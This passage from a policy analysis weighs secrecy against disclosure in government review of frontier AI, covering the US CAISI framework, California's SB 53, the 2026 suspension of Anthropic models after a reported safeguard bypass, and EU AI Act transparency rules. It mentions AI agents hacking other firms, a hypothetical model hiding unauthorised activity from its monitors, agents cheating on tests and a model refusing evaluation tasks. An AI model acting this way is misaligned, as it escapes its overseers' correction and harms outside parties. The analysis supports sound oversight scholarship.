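A records exemption only partly solves this problem for developers. It stops a potential plaintiff from getting the government's copy through an ordinary request, but it doesn't normally stop her from suing and demanding the developer's copy through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The exemption mostly affects people who don't yet know they have a reason to sue. To protect developers further, a legislature would have to limit how courts or regulators could use the reports, as Congress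 did for regulators in the 2015 cybersecurity law.

The largest developers have not publicly asked for complete immunity. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not by itself give a company a safe harbour from liability under state law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also opposes "blanket safe harbors", although Insurance Journal reported that the company's 2025 proposal included liability protections for companies that volunteered for review.

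The lawsuit argument is also the hardest to defend as a matter of public interest. A leaked flaw that criminals exploit harms both the developer and the public, but when an injured person wins a case with a leaked report, the money the developer loses compensates her. A legislator could still accept secrecy in order to learn about dangers early, though people with good claims would bear part of the resulting harm.

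### When the law requires a report

The main objection to these arguments is that a government that can compel disclosure doesn't need anyone's consent. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so on this view California has no reason to promise secrecy as well.

Defenders can reply that a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a frank report. If one of Harrow's models deceived its monitors in a way that SB 53 covers, Harrow could report only that the model had concealed unauthorised activity during internal use, and that staff had contained it and improved their monitoring. It could also add that the activity had lasted 11 days, that an engineer had noticed it by accident, and that staff had dismissed two similar alerts in the spring. Both accounts would be true, but the first would probably be enough for the "short and plain statement" that SB 53 requires.

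The decision model still applies, but Harrow is now deciding how much to include. Suppose mentioning the dismissed alerts would bring it advice worth $50,000 but cost it $1 million if the report became public. With a 10% chance of disclosure, the expected loss is $100,000, so Harrow leaves them out. At 2%, it is $20,000, so Harrow includes them.

If a legislature demands more detail, the reports become more sensitive, so even a critic of the industry's proposals has a use for confidentiality. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal of the same title, Khan (2026) argues that a transparency law needs to define which fields a report must contain and how detailed they must be. She objects that OpenAI's grounds for redaction are "broad enough to absorb almost anything". But she also wants developers to file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator,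 so that someone can check whether the public version is complete.

Some recent proposals would require disclosure to the government while keeping the information from the public. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and exempting the information from public-records laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require incident reports to CAISI and have licensed private auditors send their findings there too, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. State attorneys general could choose to receive all the non-public information, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", according to the same office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Confidentiality could make it easier to share reports with more officials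 under such a system.

The reply about frankness is weaker, though, for a company that mainly fears a fine. A records exemption keeps its report from journalists and rivals, but the regulator still reads it, so the company has the same reason to write as little as possible. To remove that fear, a government would have to promise not to use the report for enforcement, which is a much bigger concession. Judging whether exemptions produce franker reports in practice requires evidence from other industries.

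### What each argument would keep secret

The five arguments support hiding different things:

| Argument | Rules | Participants | Results | Technical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Rarely | If the developer insists | If the developer insists | Yes |
| Frankness | No | Names of individual staff | Candid accounts of mistakes | Sometimes |
| Attackers | Test questions and exact thresholds | If a list would identify targets | Until someone fixes the flaw | Yes |
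| Rivals | No | Before a model's release | If they reveal unreleased capabilities | Yes |
| Lawsuits | No | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |

The case for promising confidentiality gives a government little reason to hide its own rules, apart from details that would help someone cheat on a test or evade a safeguard. Semafor's columnist defended the unpublished framework on different grounds, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because the government is still learning how to evaluate models. If so, publishing the framework would reveal little.

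Hiding the rules may even weaken the argument about access. Nolan reported that the companies at the White House briefing in August agreed to the arrangement, but they had been told what it involved. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they didn't know enough about the review. A developer in that position can't estimate the chance of disclosure, because it doesn't know who will see its model or what they may do with the results.

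## The case against secret oversight

Secret rules also affect people who never agreed to secrecy, such as a developer's customers, its smaller rivals, and researchers who could check the government's tests. Critics of the federal review object that when the rules, participants and results are all secret, outsiders have to take the government's word that it is testing models competently and treating companies fairly. Few of these critics want officials to publish everything.

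The objection comes from both parties. Representative Trahan, a Democrat, told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that it was "disappointing" that the White House had blocked the release of a framework that shapes access to the most advanced models. In the same article, Sam Hammond of a right-leaning think tank called final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

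### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Much of the critics' case rests on events in June 2026, before the framework was finished. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Citing national security authorities, he ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company shut the models off for all customers to make sure it complied.

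Lutnick's department explained very little. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the security concern but understood that officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic was asking for more openness, even though confidentiality guarantees are supposed to protect developers.

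Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the government did not publish it at the time. The government then let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Justin Hendrix, who edits the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press, gave a sworn statement about this step for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). Citing press reports, he puts the number of partners at about 100 and says the government identified them in a non-public annex.

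The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic then gave a fuller account of the cause in a statement carried by MLex (2026), saying that officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. An outline of what happened did therefore emerge, but it left out the reasons for several decisions:

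- how serious a bypass has to be before officials suspend a model
- why the order treated citizens of allied countries like citizens of hostile ones
- how officials chose the 100 organisations
- what Anthropic had to change before they lifted the controls

Officials also stayed involved after 30 June. They had cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with them before giving the model to a wider group of domestic and foreign partners.

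A lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds litigation software on frontier models, might have produced some answers. Arthur Rothrock, who runs the company, gave another statement for Protect Democracy's case. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, Rothrock (2026) says he learned of the suspension when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a project. Legion sued on 23 June but dropped the case when the government withdrew the directive a week later, so the government never had to defend its reasons in court.

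Officials had a good reason not to describe a working bypass on 12 June, but that doesn't explain why they didn't disclose the standard they had applied, especially after Anthropic strengthened its security. The episode provides only limited evidence about the framework, because officials relied on export-control powers. Even if the government published the framework, companies might not know when the Commerce Department would issue another such order.

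### Assurances that outsiders cannot check

If the government announces that a new model has passed its review, how much that should reassure anyone depends on the test. In the invented example below, 20% of submitted models are dangerous, and each of the two tests passes 95% of the safe ones.

| Test | Share of dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
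| Good | 5% | About 1% |
| Poor | 80% | About 17% |

An outsider who can't see the test and thinks it equally likely to be good or poor should put the risk at about 10%, so the government may get little credit even if its work was excellent.

Hendrix describes the same problem from a reporter's side. He cannot compare officials' claims with the framework's text, tell readers which companies take part, or check whether the June decisions followed any standard. If an official or a company refuses to answer a question because the framework is confidential, he cannot check that claim either. Interviewing people who have seen the framework is a poor substitute for reading it, he says, because they are expected to keep quiet. His site has covered classified programmes before, but never a case in which a few private parties knew the details of what he understood to be an unclassified regulatory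 system. He signed his statement before the government claimed that the framework was a national security secret.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in the tests. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite a huge mistake along the way. If government testers still use that method, researchers who know its flaws can't warn them. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that outside evaluators also can't tell whether the review looks for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face hack.

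Officials may not catch every error themselves. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is one of three agencies responsible for setting up the classified tests, and the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, notes that it has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

New York City's medical examiner kept the source code of its DNA-matching software secret until a federal judge let a defence expert examine it in 2016. ProPublica reported in 2017 that the expert had found the program dropped some data from its calculations without making this clear to users. The medical examiner's office defended its results. The expert saw the code under a court order that barred him from sharing it, so the case supports giving independent reviewers access more than it supports publishing everything.

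Levine (2007) argued in *Secrecy and Unaccountability* that when private companies supply public infrastructure such as voting machines, trade-secret law can shield them from the scrutiny citizens expect to apply to government. This concern applies to a developer's classifier if the government relies on it for public safety. It applies less directly to the framework, which the government wrote itself.

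### Officials who depend on developers' goodwill

CAISI tests models by invitation, so its staff have a reason to soften harsh findings, and nobody outside can compare those findings with the evidence. Scholars call it regulatory capture when an industry gets its overseer to serve the industry's interests in this way.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) presents a mathematical model of a legislature, an agency and a firm. The agency sometimes learns a fact about the firm that the legislature can't see. The firm will reward the agency for keeping the fact secret, perhaps with the prospect of a job, as long as the reward costs the firm less than the secret is worth to it. The legislature can respond by paying the agency more to report, or by changing the rules so that the firm gains less from concealment. If the legislature could see the evidence itself,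 the firm would have no reason to reward the agency for silence.

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate, such as repeated dealings, also encourage capture. They proposed giving public-interest groups all the information the regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with the firm, and the same power to sue as the regulator. For a frontier model, sharing all the regulator's information would mean sharing material that even the developer's allies might want kept secret, and few developers would volunteer for testing on those terms.

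There is little evidence that CAISI has gone easy on anyone. Critics told the Associated Press that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, but the article gives no example. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) count a shift away from the public interest as capture only if the industry itself intends it and brings it about. CAISI's decision to stop publishing probably doesn't meet that definition, since the pressure reportedly came from the White House rather than from developers. Still, a softened report would be very hard to detect while CAISI publishes nothing, so the lack of examples isn't very reassuring.

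### Favouritism and retaliation

Early access to a powerful model is worth money because a trusted partner can use it to repair its software or develop a product before its competitors can. Hendrix wants to investigate whether the government has favoured insiders or benefactors, but says the secrecy has prevented him. He doesn't claim that any favouritism has occurred.

Critics also fear that officials could use hidden criteria to punish a company. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the designation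 as unlawful retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

Lin could test the government's explanation because she had evidence to check it against. Officials argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models inside national security systems, but the record showed that it had no such access. Days before the designation, the defence secretary had also proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, which made little sense if he considered the company a saboteur.

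The ruling concerned another department and another dispute, so it does not show that the June suspension was retaliation. The Amazon report suggests an ordinary security motive. Rothrock says, however, that the capability at issue reportedly remained available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not restrict. Officials may have had a sound technical reason for treating the two companies differently, but Rothrock argues that without stated criteria, an outsider can't tell a neutral judgement from an arbitrary one.

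If the criteria were published, a company that thought it had been singled out could show where its treatment departed from them, though an official could still apply them unfairly.

### Businesses that have to plan anyway

The administration can fairly say that the framework is voluntary and that it has briefed the developers who might join. But the developers' customers have no say in whether a model goes through the review, and they may suffer if the model disappears.

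Switching models takes Legion weeks of work, because it tunes its software to each one. Rothrock says he cannot judge whether to move engineers from new products to backup systems, and he cannot tell customers whether the government could shut a model off overnight. All of Legion's developers except him are based in Canada, so he also wants to know whether the framework restricts access by nationality.

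In a hypothetical case, a backup system costs Legion $200,000 a year and would prevent a $2 million loss from a suspension. It is worth buying only if the chance of a suspension in a given year is above 10%. Rothrock has only one past suspension from which to estimate that chance. A published list of the grounds for suspension would help him judge whether the models he uses are likely to meet them.

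Investors have a similar complaint. Tom Chavez is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco firm that creates and funds start-ups. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, Chavez (2026) says he has built companies under strict privacy laws in Europe and the United States, and that some of them existed because published rules created demand for help with compliance. He says he can't build companies that way under a rule he can't read, or estimate the risk that officials will cut off a model a new company depends on.

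Chavez thinks secrecy favours established companies, since start-ups rarely have staff who deal with the government. This is plausible, though Forlini reports that various smaller companies attended the August briefing. Chavez was also about to finance two new AI companies when he signed the statement, which suggests that the effect has limits.

Protect Democracy chose these witnesses to support its request for urgent disclosure, and none of them quantifies the harm from the secrecy. Legion had not yet launched a product that relied on Fable 5, so its customers kept their service in June. The statements are good evidence of which decisions the missing rules affect, but weak evidence of how much harm the secrecy has done.

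### What national security can justify

The government responds that disclosure could gravely damage national security. This is most plausible for the names of the trusted partners, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted an unreleased model might find it easier to break into one of 100 partners than into the developer. The danger falls once the model is on general sale, but the same partners may get the next one early.

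Secrecy is plausibly justified for parts of the seven-page framework too. A passage on how officials store a model during the review could help a thief, and an exact capability threshold could help a developer design a model to stay just below it. Protect Democracy says in its complaint that it isn't asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It is much harder to see how an adversary could use the procedure for becoming a trusted partner, or a rule on whether a developer can contest a decision.

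The government does not cite national security as a reason to withhold the draft executive order, which is its only record on the legal authority for the review. A judge who accepted everything the government says about foreign adversaries would still have to decide separately whether the public may read the draft.

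## The case for publishing rules and results but not technical secrets

A judge in a FOIA case can only decide whether to release documents that officials have already written, and the decision often comes long after the public needed them. People who take a middle position on secrecy want the law to specify in advance who can see what. Everyone could read the rules of a review, the names of those taking part, an outline of the test methods and a summary of the results. Auditors, some legislators and some researchers would see more, on condition that they kept it confidential. Model weights, training methods and working attacks would stay with the developer and the officials testing its model.

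### Five designs for partial disclosure

A legislature can combine several ways of releasing part of what a government holds:

| Design | Who decides | What comes out | When | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication by category | The legislature, in a statute | Rules, participants and methods | Before reviews begin; for a developer's name, when it releases the model | Officials move the rules that matter into unpublished guidance |
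| Published summary | The developer writes it and a regulator checks it | Main findings and what the developer did about them | At release and after serious incidents | The summary leaves out or averages away the bad news |
| Access under a use agreement | The agency, or a panel it appoints | Full records, to named readers | After an application | The agency admits only friendly readers, or a reader leaks |
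| Expiry | The statute sets a date, which the agency can extend | The withheld text | After a fixed period | Extensions become routine, or nobody has kept the file |
| Public-interest override | The agency, then a court | A particular record or passage | On request | A requester can't prove the importance of a record she hasn't seen |

In the earlier example, Harrow discovers in March that a model it uses internally can evade its monitors. Under SB 53, the public might not hear about it until October, if at all. Under a law that combined these designs, Harrow would publish a notice in April saying that the model had evaded a monitor, had harmed nobody outside the company and now had fewer permissions. An auditor would read the logs and tell a legislative committee whether the notice was fair. The method of evasion would stay secret until two years after Harrow fixed the monitor. If Harrow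 released the model without fixing the monitor, a journalist could argue that the public interest in knowing this outweighed the harm of disclosure.

### What European law publishes and protects

The European Union already uses most of these designs. Margoni and King (2026) describe how its AI Act, a 2024 law, requires different information about general-purpose models for different groups. Authorities, the smallest group, get the technical documentation, which is the most sensitive. Companies that build on a model get the information they need for that, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

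Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies it to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. Recital 167, which explains this duty, lists intellectual property, trade secrets, security, and the effective implementation of the Act among the interests to protect. The duty does not apply where the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows disclosure. The directive protects a person who reveals misconduct to serve the general public interest. An engineer with proof that Harrow had lied to its regulator might rely on this exception, but it gives the public no right to demand a file.

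A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators may disclose only what is "strictly necessary" while a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. The worry about bare assertions is reasonable, but the Act uses "strictly necessary" to limit the data that authorities may request, not what they may publish. The same paragraph requires authorities to delete data they no longer need. Deletion protects developers from theft, but it could also leave nothing to release when a secret expires.

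The EU has been the most open about its rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials may inspect a model, and was published in the EU's official journal 12 days before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models. Under it, the Commission may demand access to source code and weights, along with every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

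The White House has withheld these kinds of rules. The European regulation contains no test questions or capability thresholds, so publishing it gave rivals and thieves little to use.

### Who writes the summary?

Europe gives developers much more control over results. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on individual models. A model report's summary must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards.

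This duty applies only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose. Models that count as similarly safe to an existing model, or safer, are exempt. The developer can also remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions, but the European rule on summaries does not, so a reader may not know that anything is missing.

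The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, could check these summaries against evidence that the public cannot see. It can request a detailed description of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, which the developer must keep for at least ten years after putting the model on the market. It can also ask for the key decisions behind a risk assessment.

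The code also asks for much fuller incident reports than California does. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must later add a root-cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But the duty to publish summaries covers frameworks and model reports, not incident reports, so someone who wants to read about an incident has to ask the Commission for the file.

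### The public-interest override in practice

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-records law, lets anyone living in the EU request documents from EU institutions. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such override. The EU exceptions apply only while a document's content justifies them, and normally for no more than 30 years, though commercial secrets can stay protected longer.

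A requester may gain little from the override, as a dispute over the social media company X shows. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, send the assessment to the Commission and publish it later. In September 2023, someone asked the Commission for X's first assessment. The Commission refused that November and again in June 2024. X published a redacted version in November 2024, 14 months after the request.

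The Commission had relied on a general presumption that releasing anything in an open investigation file would cause harm, so it did not have to examine the assessment passage by passage. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, considered this maladministration. In November 2025, she recommended that the Commission examine the document individually and grant the widest possible access, including to parts that X had redacted. She pointed out that a report the law requires a company to publish can hardly be entirely confidential.

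The European Commission rejected the recommendation, saying that early release would deprive platforms of their right to choose redactions and would affect its dialogue with them. It said a requester invoking the override must show precisely how disclosure would protect a public interest. In its view, wanting to understand a platform's risks or scrutinise whether the platform obeyed the law was only a private interest. The Commission, which had not contested any of X's redactions, said the public interest in correct implementation was "best protected when assessed by the Commission".

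Under this reasoning, the override would almost never apply. People request such records partly to check whether the regulator is doing its job, and the Commission replied that the regulator was already doing its job. The Ombudsman cannot order disclosure, so a requester who still wants the records has to sue.

The AI Office is part of the Commission and follows the same records law, so it could easily give the same answer to a request for a developer's model report. Its argument would be somewhat weaker if it had not opened an investigation, because the presumption in X's case rested on the investigation file. A developer that only has to publish a summary could also argue that legislators never meant the rest to be made public.

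### What the AI Office has disclosed since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a news site that the requests had been sent, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported, but did not name the companies.

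On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright. It did not name them or their countries, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said these were simple requests for information and that dialogue with the companies was continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*.

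Withholding the names is defensible for the safety requests. A company that receives a routine question has not necessarily done anything wrong, but its customers might assume it has. The case is weaker for the copyright requests. According to Mondaq, these went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, so withholding the names mainly protected these companies from embarrassment.

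Within weeks, it still became public that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In mid-October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents.

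The public therefore knows the AI Office's powers, what its questions cover and roughly how many companies must answer them, but not the answers. The White House has disclosed less about its own review.

Other parts of the European system are less open than the inspection rules. Private standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows such a standard can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) pressed the Commission to open up that process. A month earlier, 15 media outlets and press groups had complained about long delays, questionable refusals and heavy redactions when journalists request Commission documents, according to UA.News' *15 organizations urge EU Commission to improve document access*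 (2026). Long delays can make a public-records law ineffective even if its exceptions are reasonable.

### How Europe's medicines regulator handled the same law

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) works under the same public-records law as the Commission but has applied it very differently. PTC Therapeutics had given the agency a clinical study report to win approval for Translarna, a drug for a form of muscular dystrophy. After the drug was approved, a competitor asked for the report. In November 2015, the agency decided to release it with some passages redacted.

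PTC sued, arguing that the whole report should be presumed confidential. Advocate General Hogan, one of the EU court's legal advisers, agreed with the company (Kelly and Ewert, 2019, *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*). But in January 2020, the judges ruled for the agency in this case and in a similar one about a veterinary medicine.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises two findings that would help someone seeking an AI developer's documents. First, an agency doesn't have to apply a general presumption of confidentiality and can always examine a document individually instead. Second, a company that objects to release must, before the agency decides, identify the sensitive passages and explain how releasing them would concretely and foreseeably harm its commercial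 interests. PTC, the company in the case, had not done this, and the court held that the witness statements PTC produced after the decision were irrelevant.

The medicines agency and the Commission thus reached opposite results under the same law because they made different choices. The ruling doesn't require the AI Office to follow the agency's example, but the Office can no longer claim that the law forbids it. The agency had finished its review when it released its reports, whereas the Commission was still investigating X. A cautious AI Office could wait to publish until a model was on the market and any investigation had closed.

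The medicines agency also publishes clinical reports without waiting for a request. It began in 2016, suspended the programme for most medicines in late 2018 around its move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed in 2023. Removing patients' details and arguing with companies over redactions takes staff time, and an agency short of staff may cut publication first.

Drug companies may have less to lose from disclosure than AI developers do. A rival that reads a trial report still faces patents and a period when it can't rely on the original company's data to get a copy approved, while a classifier's design may have no protection except secrecy. A drug company also has to show the regulator its trials before it can sell its product, so it can't respond to disclosure by withholding them. The precedent therefore supports releasing test results more strongly than releasing designs, and it supports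 disclosure more strongly in mandatory systems than in voluntary ones. In *Seife*, an American court allowed the FDA to withhold documents about another muscular dystrophy drug, so the European result would not automatically apply to CAISI.

### Sharing secrets with chosen readers

The law professor Christopher Morten (2023) argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* that the Trade Secrets Act leaves agencies some freedom to share companies' secrets outside government, though American lawyers commonly assume that it bars this. The Act forbids only disclosures that the law does not authorise, so an agency's power to share depends on the statutes Congress has written for it. Some of those statutes allow disclosures that agencies rarely attempt.

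Morten proposes that regulators create "gardens" of secret information, open only to certain users and uses. Academics and other noncommercial readers could study a company's data, but competitors could not exploit it. He draws on existing examples that he says people have largely overlooked. This approach would also reduce the government's legal risk under *Monsanto*, since a trade secret keeps most of its value if rivals never see it.

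For frontier AI, a researcher might apply to read CAISI's test transcripts and check whether its methods would catch an agent that reaches a correct result by cheating. She would agree to use the transcripts only for that purpose, read them in a secure room and publish her conclusions without the technical details. CAISI would need to review her draft and remove any secrets. If it could also remove criticism, the public would learn only what CAISI was willing to disclose. The agreement should limit CAISI's review to listed kinds of technical detail and set a deadline for it.

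Morten's argument helps only agencies with suitable statutes. CAISI would have to find the authority in laws written for NIST's general work, and information that companies share under the 2015 cybersecurity law is off limits to the public in any case. California would have to amend SB 53, because only Cal OES personnel with a specific need to know may read an internal-use summary. The argument may be of more practical use to legislators, who could write the power to share into the next reporting law.

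The EU already lets selected outsiders read unredacted files, though the purpose is to help a developer defend itself when the AI Office accuses it of breaking the law. The case file may contain other companies' secrets. Under the European Commission's inspection rules, named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the documents in full, but cannot show them to the developer that hired them. For three years after the investigation ends, they must report any job they take with that developer or its competitors. The Commission can require them to read some documents at its own offices. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's value to the defence.

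A legislature could adapt these terms for independent researchers, though they now exist to let a developer defend itself rather than to let the public check the AI Office. The nearest European equivalent for scientists is an official scientific panel, which can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer under Article 91 of the Act. The AI Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. If the request goes ahead, the Office can show the panel what it receives.

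### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An independent auditor could read everything and tell the public whether a developer's summary is accurate. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks meant to work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. Publishing the level would let readers know how much to trust an audit without revealing what the auditor saw. If the auditor also sent its findings to CAISI, as the Great American AI Act would require, officials would not have to rely on the developer's account.

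An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to soften its criticism. It might also accept a contract that lets the developer veto publication. A statute could require the auditor to publish a short opinion in its own words, including whether it got everything it asked for. Company accounts are already audited in a similar way, and readers see the auditor's opinion but not the invoices behind it.

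In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside the lab. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that Anthropic made its pledge only a few days after releasing a model without giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access. She warns that such commitments rely on good faith and commercial incentives in place of a regulator.

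An evaluator who works inside the lab can see far more than one who gets a finished report, but her access doesn't determine what she may publish. Anyone judging these pledges should check whether they let evaluators publish findings the developer dislikes and set a deadline for the developer to request redactions. Without the right to publish, an evaluator who discovers a serious problem could have to choose between staying silent and breaking her contract.

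Hungary has proposed a public version, with EU safety teams inside the labs. Any notes the teams took away would probably count as Commission documents, which anyone living in the EU could request.

### Can a summary mislead people?

An accurate summary can still mislead readers. Suppose Harrow's model passes 96 of 100 safety tests, but all four failures are among the only five tests that checked whether it would evade its monitors. Reporting only the overall score would hide the most important result. A law could prevent this particular trick by requiring a separate result for each type of danger.

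Martino Lena identifies a harder problem, which is that developers present value judgements as technical methods. When GPT-6 Astra refused tasks in OpenAI's capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. This choice makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to overstate one. A reader who saw only the score would not know that OpenAI had made this choice.

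Her second example is about when to release a model. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements alone are not enough to decide whether that was acceptable.

She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. For each point, developers would have to record their decision and the principle behind it. The AI Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could see which developers were outliers and ask why. This would make summaries easier to compare, and few entries would need to contain anything a rival could copy. Developers might still learn to answer with stock phrases, so someone with access to the full records would have to check a sample.

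Publishing no summary would not solve the problem, because people would then rely on leaks and the developer's advertising. But a regulator shouldn't present a summary as proof that a model is safe, and it should publicly correct a misleading one.

### Does any release deter developers from sharing?

Defenders of strong guarantees object that even partial disclosure makes developers less willing to share. The objection has some merit where the government needs a developer's consent. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, before the EU's powers took effect, OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model, but talks with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. The Commission can now demand access, and a developer can't lawfully refuse, though it could still send reports with little detail. A developer that breaks the Act's rules risks a fine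 of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Publishing rules and methods should deter developers least, because that information belongs to the government. A law that sets a date for releasing the developer's own material is more likely to deter them. In the earlier example, an exemption cut Harrow's expected loss from sharing its classifier design to $0.8 million, well below the $2 million the advice was worth. Now suppose the exemption ends after three years, when the design is obsolete and its release would cost Harrow only $1 million. Release is then certain if the design hasn't already leaked, which raises the expected loss to about $1.8 million, so Harrow still gains slightly by sharing.

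If the exemption ended after one year, when release would cost $10 million, the total expected loss would be about $10.6 million and Harrow would refuse. A legislature that used expiry for a voluntary programme would therefore need to set different periods for different material and allow a short extension for a flaw that the developer still couldn't fix.

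## Does a promise of secrecy bring governments more information?

Harrow's figures are invented, so they can show how secrecy might change a developer's decision but not how often it does. Better evidence comes from older American programmes that promised secrecy to people who reported cyber threats, weaknesses in infrastructure and mistakes in aviation. All three also offered something else, such as protection from lawsuits or fines, so a large number of reports doesn't prove that secrecy produced them. If few people reported, they may have wanted something secrecy couldn't give them.

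### Sharing cyber threats

The 2015 cybersecurity law promises companies unusually strong secrecy. Companies can share information under it through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free, voluntary service that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up in 2016. A participant's computers send descriptions of threats, such as the address of a server attackers are using, and the service passes them to other participants in real time.

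The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General. The items are threat indicators and defensive measures.

| Year | Items shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 33 | 219 |
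| 2019 | 4.6 million | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 18 | 87 |

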